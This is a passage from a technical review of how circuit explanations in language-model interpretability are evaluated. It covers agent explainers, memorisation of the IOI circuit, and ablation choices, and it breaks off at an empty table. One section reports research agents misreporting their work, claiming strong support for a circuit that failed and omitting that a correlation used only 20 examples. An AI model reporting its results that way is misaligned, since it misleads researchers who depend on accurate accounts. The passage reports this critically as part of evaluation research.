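Suppose the agent groups the three name movers with one S-inhibition head and describes the group as copying names. The judge picks the name mover description, and the group scores 3/4 for cluster functionality.

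For comparison, the team tested a "one-shot" system that designs no experiments. Claude receives the results of all the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and describes the component in a single pass. The team ran each system's analysis three times and grouped the components five times per analysis. On most tasks, both systems came fairly close to the published accounts but usually didn't match them completely. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so being able to design experiments didn't consistently improve its results.

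*Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for sparse autoencoder features. An agent with tools matched the scores of Delphi, a library that uses a language model to explain a feature from examples that activate it. Human experts scored lower than both, which raises doubts about the scoring as well as the experts.

The published groups also make some of these tests easy. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs, so sorting components by type would reproduce the published grouping. In the IOI circuit, the previous token heads are the only heads that act at the word after the first "John". The system groups components separately for each token position, so it can't put these heads in a group with any others.

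### Wrong labels and missing experiments

Haklay and colleagues found that some disagreements came from the published labels, such as the doubtful "previous token" label in Pythia. They found more examples in the entity tracking circuit, which completes prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q … Box F contains the". The original study labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning they attend to the right object and copy it. The team checked these heads on 500 examples. Head 15.5 fits the label well, since it attended most to the right object in 90% of them. Head 14.13 did so in only 2%, and the output of head 24.5 pointed most strongly to a wrong object in 66%.

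The three scores also measure only the final description, not how a system arrived at it. In the IOI task, the agent tested whether a head responds to companies as well as people, with the prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system can't run such tests, but the agent gets no credit for them, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful investigation that reaches the same conclusion.

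### Reciting the IOI circuit

The team asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, giving it one example sentence and no access to the web or experimental results. Claude named the 2022 study and listed heads by number and role. In the published answer, Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, all except the two negative name movers. It also wrongly listed heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads.

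GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It correctly named 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and described negative head 10.7 as lowering the subject's logit instead of the right answer's. The agent's printed explanation of head 9.9 begins with the head's number. If the judge was given such numbers, it could have used what it recalled of the circuit as well as the explanation.

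This kind of memory is easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. One exception was a one-shot explanation that called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of it, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model worked without prior knowledge.

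Informed guessing can have a similar effect. Claude said it did not know the entity tracking circuit but still proposed an algorithm broadly like the published one. Researchers have studied few circuits in detail and keep finding the same kinds of heads, so a model that knows the field has only a few likely answers to choose from.

### Adding noise to the evidence

To separate memory from the use of evidence, the team corrupted the experimental results before the systems saw them:

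noisy result = (1 − α) · original result + α · permuted result

The permuted result contains the same numbers in random order. The systems receive the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. A system that repeats the published circuit from memory should do equally well at every noise level.

The team ran both systems on IOI in GPT-2 small with α at 0 and at six values from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy hardly fell for α up to 0.7, but dropped substantially for both systems above that. Other random seeds gave the same pattern. Memory alone therefore can't explain the systems' scores.

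The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret because the systems could have relied on memory or recovered the true pattern from the noisy results. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8 and every other word very little. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still gets about 0.32, while a randomly chosen word gets about 0.48. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the true one stays on the indirect object, so a system could identify the true peak by comparing several prompts.

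Memory could still have made a difference in the normal runs, despite the drop at high noise. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that remembers the right answer might still follow the results when they contradict its memory. When the results are true, they agree with its memory, so the test can't show how much each contributed. A new circuit that the model can't have read about would be a better test.

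### Swapping heads instead of consulting a key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score groups of heads without a published account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The team swaps the matrices that control a head's attention (KQ) separately from those that control its output (OV). The distance between two heads is

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

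The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. The team used it to compare the model's next-token predictions before and after each swap. They measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The grouping's score is the average over all heads. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

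| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average (best) | One-shot, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

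The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the distance reflects the heads' functions to some degree. But their scores are still low, and the score on coloured objects is close to zero. The comparison omits the greater-than circuit, presumably because its heads form a single published group.

Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones for all tasks except IOI in Pythia. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia. Results varied a lot between runs of the same system, so the silhouette score can be used to choose the most coherent of several groupings when no published account exists.

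The measure doesn't solve the memory problem, though. An agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, far above the tested agent's average. The measure also doesn't check the explanations, which can be wrong even when the heads are grouped correctly. Two heads that barely affect the predictions may also seem similar only because swapping them changes little. The team calls the measure a proof of concept.

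### Agents that replicate whole studies

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave each research agent a goal and a hypothesis from an earlier study, along with possible methods. The agent had to plan the experiments, write the code and report the results. The ten replication tasks included IOI, greater-than, acronyms, gendered pronouns and copy suppression. A separate evaluation agent then inspected the code and reran it.

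On IOI, the research agent reported that its work "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit's average logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, compared with 87% for the published circuit. The negative value means that the agent's circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have repeated the conclusion from its training data. On acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72.

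The team did not measure what the research agents remembered. Their safeguard is the rerun, in which a fresh session of the model works without seeing the original report, and another agent checks whether it relied on outside or memorised information. This can expose a conclusion that the experiments don't support, as in the IOI case. But if an agent remembers head 9.9, tests it first and confirms its role with a sound experiment, the result will reproduce, and the rerun won't reveal that the agent knew where to look.

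### Circuits the agent can't look up in memory

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to avoid the problem by choosing different circuits. They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, and left out the collection's two IOI models because an agent might remember the published findings. Their agent, HyVE, also forms hypotheses and tests them. It labels each component with one of five general roles and then describes the task the whole circuit performs.

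They also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The circuit's discoverers published it after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested. Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the circuit's ten components.

| Model running HyVE | Right role label | Right task description | Code runs without errors | Llama components: right / partly right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
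| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

Always choosing the most common role label would be right 44% of the time, so the accuracy of the role labels is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of its hypotheses, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed.

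Experiments helped on these circuits. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's hypothesis-testing step, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 10 percentage points for Claude and 14 for Gemini, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. On published circuits, by contrast, the agent and the one-shot system nearly tied, and memory of those circuits could be part of the reason for the difference. However, the two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the one-shot system received ready-made patching results, while the reduced version of HyVE had only its initial observations.

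The team also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

Gemini's poor result on Llama-3-8B came mostly from treating correlations as causes. It often described components as essential when their outputs seemed to point to the answer under the logit lens but changing them had little effect. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that study sparse autoencoder features. Across 20 tasks, ten agent configurations came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart by their activations, but were well behind it at using features to steer the model's output.

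## How the measured quality of a circuit depends on the ablation

Much of the case for the IOI circuit rests on the finding that its 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated. Miller and colleagues repeated this measurement in 2024 with small and seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation, and the same circuit's score changed a great deal.

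### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices. The table shows how four earlier studies made them when they tested a circuit.

| Choice | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity (how finely to divide the model) | Heads | Heads | Heads and MLPs | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes | Nodes | Paths | Edges |
| Replacement value | Mean | Value from the clean prompt | Value from a corrupted prompt | Value from a corrupted prompt |
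| Token positions | Specific ones | All | All | All |
| Direction | Damage a clean run | Restore a corrupted run | Damage a clean run | Damage a clean run |
| Set of components to change | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit | Everything outside the circuit | Everything outside the circuit |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes the input of only one later component, and ablating a path affects a single chain of components from input to output. Ablating paths is the most precise test, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

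The result expected of a good circuit depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. In a clean run, damaging the circuit should destroy performance, while damaging everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring performance back, while restoring everything else should not.

Restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run is not equivalent to cutting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run. The restored heads' clean outputs can also travel along connections outside the circuit, whereas cutting those edges blocks these routes.

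Miller and colleagues surveyed seven studies, and no two had made the same six choices. The studies also differed in their choice of metric.

### The IOI circuit measured again

Miller and colleagues first ablated edges instead of whole heads, since the published circuit specifies edges, and then varied other parts of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Substantially higher |
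| Use activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower (p = 0.00001 for heads, not significant for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher with each increase |
| Use sentences where the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") instead of second | Higher |
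| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

When the test ablated edges and kept to the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. A score far above 100% means the circuit fails to reproduce the model, just as a low score does. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because this version of the test matches the published hypothesis best.

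The increase is surprising because the edge test should be stricter. It cuts everything the node test cuts, plus any connections between the circuit's own heads that the circuit doesn't list. If cutting those connections raises the score, they must on balance lower the logit difference.

The opposite can also happen. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits that ACDC had found in the Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The direction of the change therefore depends on the circuit and the metric, and researchers can't correct for it with a general rule.

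The last row of the table concerns the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating a single percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. But the percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate an average of percentages. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with percentages in the tens of thousands, and even the middle half of the prompts varied widely.

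Sample size probably explains the effect of the averaging set. Wang and colleagues used about seven three-name sentences per template, and an average over so few can still depend on the particular names in them. A larger set reduces this dependence.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in other circuits. The docstring circuit did much better in the edge test with averages as the replacement activations than with activations from a corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues had used the edge test with corrupted-prompt activations when their docstring key failed at the docstring task. Another circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the level of random guessing. Replacing its activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to 0%, because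 the new activations promoted a wrong answer.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. "Spoofing" is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or produce combinations of signals that never occurred in training.

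To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, full model)

Here L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones, and the average is over the task's prompts. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one.

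Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as using the mean, 18% as much as using its output on a random other IOI prompt, and 11% as much as using zero. They argue that the rest of the damage from the other methods is spoofing, which means that most of a component's measured importance can come from the replacement value.

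Spoofing also affects the importance ranking. The ranking from matched three-name sentences had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation and 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

The method still requires choosing what to measure. A constant fitted to IOI sentences can supply any signal that the model needs on all of them, such as a signal that some name comes next. A head that provides only this signal would look unimportant, although a test on ordinary text might show that it matters.

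### Which heads each method finds

The same choices affect the search for a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time on IOI prompts, they varied which words they corrupted, how they corrupted them, and the metric.

| Corrupted words | Replacement | Metric | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | The IO name | Logit difference or KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
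| S2 | The IO name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| S2 | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 | Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | Random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | Random names | Probability | 9.9 | None |
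| S1 and IO | Random names | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| S1 and IO | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | Noise | Probability or KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

The choice of words to corrupt makes the largest difference. Changing only S2 mostly reveals the heads that direct attention, while changing S1 and IO reveals the heads that write the name. This is probably because replacing S1 and IO with random names removes "Mary" from the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head can't make the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. Even with all these combinations, the team detected only 11 of the 26 published heads, one of them (0.10) with the wrong sign.

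Probability misses negative heads because it can't fall below zero. When the team replaced S2 with the IO name, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection, two standard deviations below the mean, was a fall of 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so the team didn't detect that head. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, too low for either negative head to be detected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and the team detected both heads with it.

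Noise disrupts the name movers as well as head 0.10. On clean prompts, the name movers' average attention weight on the IO was 0.58. With noise at S2, their attention was split between the IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words instead of adding noise, and trying several choices of which words to replace. They recommend the logit difference as the metric, but also consider KL divergence reasonable.

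Their greater-than results support this less clearly than they suggest. They describe the noise results as out of line with the published circuit, but with probability as the metric, noise found five of the seven published heads, plus two others, 6.1 and 7.11. Replacing the start year's last two digits with "01" found three of the seven and no others. With the logit difference as the metric, noise found only two published heads and six others. If agreement with the published circuit is the test, the best kind of corruption depends on the metric and on whether one values recall or precision.

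### How much faithfulness is enough

Even with a fixed ablation, researchers have to choose how faithful a circuit must be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured how many edges EAP-IG circuits for IOI needed to reach several faithfulness targets.

The main figures are for ft-clean, not the original GPT-2 small. Elimadi made ft-clean by training GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of web text with the ordinary next-token objective. It was the control for adversarially trained models, which also had to predict text while an algorithm altered their token vectors to cause errors. Both ft-clean and the adversarially trained models still did IOI almost perfectly. The accuracy of ft-clean was 99.6%, compared with 99.7% for the original.

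Elimadi kept the highest-scoring edges and replaced the activations on all the others with those from prompts in which the two names were swapped. The circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully corrupted model and 1 if it matches the intact one.

| Edges kept | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,491 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft-clean | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
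| Strongest adversarial training | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For ft-clean, 1,000 edges (3% of the graph) are enough to meet both the 80% and 85% targets. The 90% target takes 4,000 edges, and the 95% target takes 16,000, about half the graph. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the exact number for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000.

A researcher who requires 80% faithfulness could therefore describe the mechanism as small, but at 95% it would be spread over half the model. The threshold also changes comparisons between models. The standard model needs fewer edges than the adversarially trained one to reach 70% faithfulness, but eight times as many to reach 95%.

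These figures are for the smallest circuits that this ranking produced. EAP-IG orders minor edges poorly, so a better ranking might reach 95% with far fewer edges. The curves also don't always rise as edges are added. The adversarially trained model passes 95% at 2,000 edges but drops to 92% at 4,000. The training text also affects how many edges are needed. A control model trained on a different collection of web text needed 8,000 edges for 95% instead of 16,000.

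### A small model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues next asked whether a circuit can be the best one for a task regardless of the test. They used tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a model's weights, so they knew exactly what each part did.

One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An attention head in the second layer reads information about token positions directly from the input. This information is the same on every prompt, so replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The connection from the input to this head therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

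Conmy and colleagues had included the connection in their answer key but tested algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the key. When Miller and colleagues replaced the key with the edges that matter under resample ablation, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered the new key perfectly. They got the same result on a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence. They had also adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to select edges, which may explain some of the improvement in those two. But ACDC already selected edges, so its earlier errors came from the key.

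### Unreliable scores or different questions

From this, Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't define a task by its prompts alone, because the ablation also determines what the circuit has to do. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take this prediction for granted and want to know how the model chooses between the two names. These two questions can have different correct circuits.

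That explains only some of the variation, though. If a hypothesis specifies edges and token positions, Miller and colleagues recommend testing exactly those, so a node-level score and an edge-level score aren't equally good evidence for it. The effect of a small averaging set looks like estimation error, since researchers aren't interested in how the circuit performs against the average of seven particular sentences. The damage that Li and Janson call spoofing is also weak evidence of what the missing component did. So some scores differ because researchers asked different questions and others because the measurements were poor, and a single percentage doesn't show which.

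Repeating an experiment with other ablations can help tell these cases apart. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup heads by removing the primary heads and looking for others that then become important. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this method's area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement values were zeros, averages, resampled activations or random noise. Ablating one head at a time gave areas between 0.603 and 0.753, so removing the primary heads first mattered much more for finding backup heads than the choice of replacement value.

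### Grading a method against one circuit

Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a "ground truth" circuit can mislead if the people who found that circuit used a different ablation. On IOI, for instance, ACDC matched the published circuit much less well with zero ablation than with corrupted activations. Some of the extra edges in the zero-ablation circuits may belong to mechanisms that the task needs but the published circuit leaves out. This can't be the whole explanation, because HISP did about equally well with both ablations.

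The prompts can cause the same kind of mismatch. If a method compares "Mary and John … John" with "John and Mary … Mary", it can't trace the position signal. It is therefore unlikely to return the duplicate token heads, and leaving them out isn't necessarily an error.

The faithfulness target also limits the possible score. If a method needs 16,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness, its precision against the IOI key of 1,041 edges can't exceed 6.5%, even if those edges include the whole key.

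Faithfulness under one ablation does not guarantee faithfulness under another either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from corrupted prompts to search for docstring circuits in newer models. The circuits it found in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had 0% accuracy under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%.

For a fair comparison, the new method and the published circuit need to use the same units, token positions, corrupted prompts and replacement values. Where that isn't possible, researchers can at least test the published circuit under the new method's ablation. If it performs badly, low overlap with it is weak evidence against the method.

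## Other prompts, other models and rival circuits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in one model, using sentences from 15 templates, and stopped searching once they had a set of heads that worked. Their circuit is a fair standard for judging a new method only if it also works on the sentences used to test that method and no other circuit explains the behaviour equally well.

### Repeating both names

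Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small does worse when a sentence repeats the indirect object as well as the subject, but they left the circuit's behaviour on such sentences to future work. Nainani and colleagues measured that behaviour on two sets of 200 prompts. In one set, they mentioned the indirect object a second time by inserting "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives a drink. In the other, they also added "Mary sat on a bench" for a third mention.

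| Mentions of the IO | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model performs worse with each repetition, but the circuit's performance hardly drops. This is strange because the circuit is supposed to discard repeated names, and both names are repeated here.

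Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The test cuts every route outside the circuit, and in the published circuit only the second "John" feeds the heads that detect a repetition. With the routes from the second "Mary" cut, the S-inhibition heads receive a signal only about the repeated "John" and always steer the name movers away from it. The test therefore in effect supplies the answer, which the team calls "S2 hacking". In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

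The team repeated the original path patching on these sentences to find out how the model handles them. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads ranked highest, and the same earlier heads fed them. The only additions were ten edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, and another ten for the third "Mary". These circuits have the same 26 heads as the original, with 120 and 130 edges instead of 110. They recover a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference, so they are still incomplete. One open problem is how the model chooses which repeated name to suppress. Both the model and the new circuit do better when the IO comes first, and head 2.2 tends to favour whichever name came first, so the team suspects that this head influences the choice.

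The list of heads therefore carries over well to the new sentences, although the circuit's score does not. A key that lists only heads would be the same for all three kinds of prompt. An edge key without token positions, such as the ACDC key, would also stay the same, because the extra edges join components that the key already connects.

### Sentences on which circuit and model disagree

A circuit can score well on average and still fail badly on particular sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such failures in the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. They replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and calculated the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's for a million pairs of prompts. The table gives the results for pairs matched as in the original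 datasets. For example, both prompts in an IOI pair have the same place and object.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring (four-layer model) | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 2.49 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 8%. In each of the ten worst IOI cases listed, the model predicts the indirect object and the circuit predicts the subject. The worst is an ordinary-looking sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace. In three of the ten, the corrupted sentence happened to contain the subject's name, so the replacement activations may have promoted it, but that can't explain the other seven.

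Their main experiment was harsher because it could pair any corrupted prompt with any clean one, so the place and object could also differ. The mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15. They argue that this is fair because the published mechanism does not depend on places or objects. But in many of the worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them", and the circuit is only meant to explain how the model chooses between two names. Those cases show that other components matter to the overall prediction, which is a weaker objection to the circuit than showing that it prefers the wrong name.

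The failures often involved kisses or necklaces. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic objects. They don't yet propose a mechanism, and the pattern is only weak evidence, because the dataset has just eight objects and the circuit also did badly on one that isn't romantic, a basketball. The greater-than circuit was much more robust. Even in its ten worst cases in the matched test, its most likely end year was valid.

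In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. They compared which of the two names the circuit and the model preferred on each prompt, counting the model's correct answers and errors separately. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit preferred the correct name. These scores are not far from the 100% and 0% that a circuit would get by always choosing the indirect object.

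Automatically discovered circuits also failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. An ACDC circuit of 402 edges reproduced 11.8% of them, and an EAP-IG circuit of 6,498 edges reproduced 41.7%. Both circuits were chosen to match the model's whole output distribution, including its errors. Because errors tend to have small margins that a slight disturbance can reverse, the team also compared them with correct answers that had equally small margins. On IOI, the errors were still reproduced less often than those correct answers.

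The team then added heads to the published circuit at particular token positions, choosing the ones that recovered the most errors. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a fresh test set, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Neither simply biasing the output towards the subject nor making random additions of the same kind did as well. But the test set of 26,000 prompts contained only 225 errors, and 63 additions is a lot for a circuit of 26 heads.

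In one of the errors they traced, the model wrongly chooses Vanessa over Katie. Components outside the published circuit change the keys at the position of "Katie", so a name mover attends less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attends more. Both changes favour Vanessa. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the name movers' queries, but keys can also carry information about the particular name, which may partly explain why some pairs of names are so much harder than others.

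### Name order and wording

Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the repeated name first and sentences with it second. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why heads attend where they do, using a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt:

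1. Start with a head that directly affects the answer, and take a pair of positions where it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at one of these positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split each output again along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond. Each piece is a candidate signal.
4. Remove the signals, starting with those of largest estimated effect, until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
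5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

For the third step, the method uses a singular value decomposition, which writes a head's attention score between a position d and an earlier position s as a sum over matched pairs of directions:

score(d, s) = Σₖ σₖ (x(d)·uₖ)(vₖ·x(s))

Here x is the residual stream, uₖ and vₖ are the paired query and key directions, and σₖ is the pair's strength.

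On IOI in GPT-2 small, a circuit for one prompt had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. Grouping the circuits by how many signals they shared produced two distinct clusters, one for each order of the names. The wording of the sentence made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording instead, forming a larger number of small clusters.

Head 9.9 belongs to both clusters in GPT-2 small, but the signals it receives at the final word differ greatly between them, with a negative cosine similarity. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, head 8.6 writes a matching feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and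 colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted them better than chance.

The team treats the two clusters as distinct mechanisms for finding the name, but the published account already predicts some of the difference. The S-inhibition heads send a position signal that reverses when the repeated name moves from second place to first, so its similarity with itself across the two orders could well be negative. The clusters may therefore be, at least in part, two settings of one mechanism. Either way, a method that only sees sentences with one name order shouldn't be expected to return every edge in an answer key that covers both.

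### The same task in other models

Head numbers identify heads only within a single model, but the same set of roles could recur in other models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the IOI circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the models' public training checkpoints. Individual heads entered and left the circuit, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

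Most of the turnover in components happened before a model had fully learned the task. After that they usually settled, especially in larger models, but they sometimes shifted considerably even late in training. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit from a small, fully trained model can be informative about bigger models and longer training.

This supports the IOI study's account of how language models do the task, but it has little bearing on whether its list of 26 heads is right. Makou and colleagues point out that the comparison was between heads and did not test whether the changes in components affected the computation. How well the role labels fit also matters, and Haklay and colleagues had reason to doubt one of them in Pythia-160M.

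The growth in circuit size may depend on the method. With ACC++, the average IOI circuit had 76 nodes in Pythia-160M and 87 in Gemma-2 2B, a model more than ten times as large, although the two come from different families. Franco and colleagues also tested the multilingual model mGPT on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits used many of the same components in every language, and they grouped first by name order and then by language, with the most mixing between Spanish and Portuguese. So the same head may perform the same function with partly different input, and a list of heads would not show that difference.

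### Rival circuits in GPT-2

More than one circuit for a task can pass the usual tests. Shi and others applied hypothesis tests to published circuits in 2024, and Makou and colleagues cite that work as showing that many of them do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task alone, and necessary if the model can't do the task without it. A circuit that the model normally uses can fail the necessity test if backup heads take over when it is removed.

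In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for rival circuits. They trained a mask over GPT-2's edges to keep as few as possible while the model still did the task, and set every other edge to zero. Then they trained a second mask with an added penalty for each edge the first had kept.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
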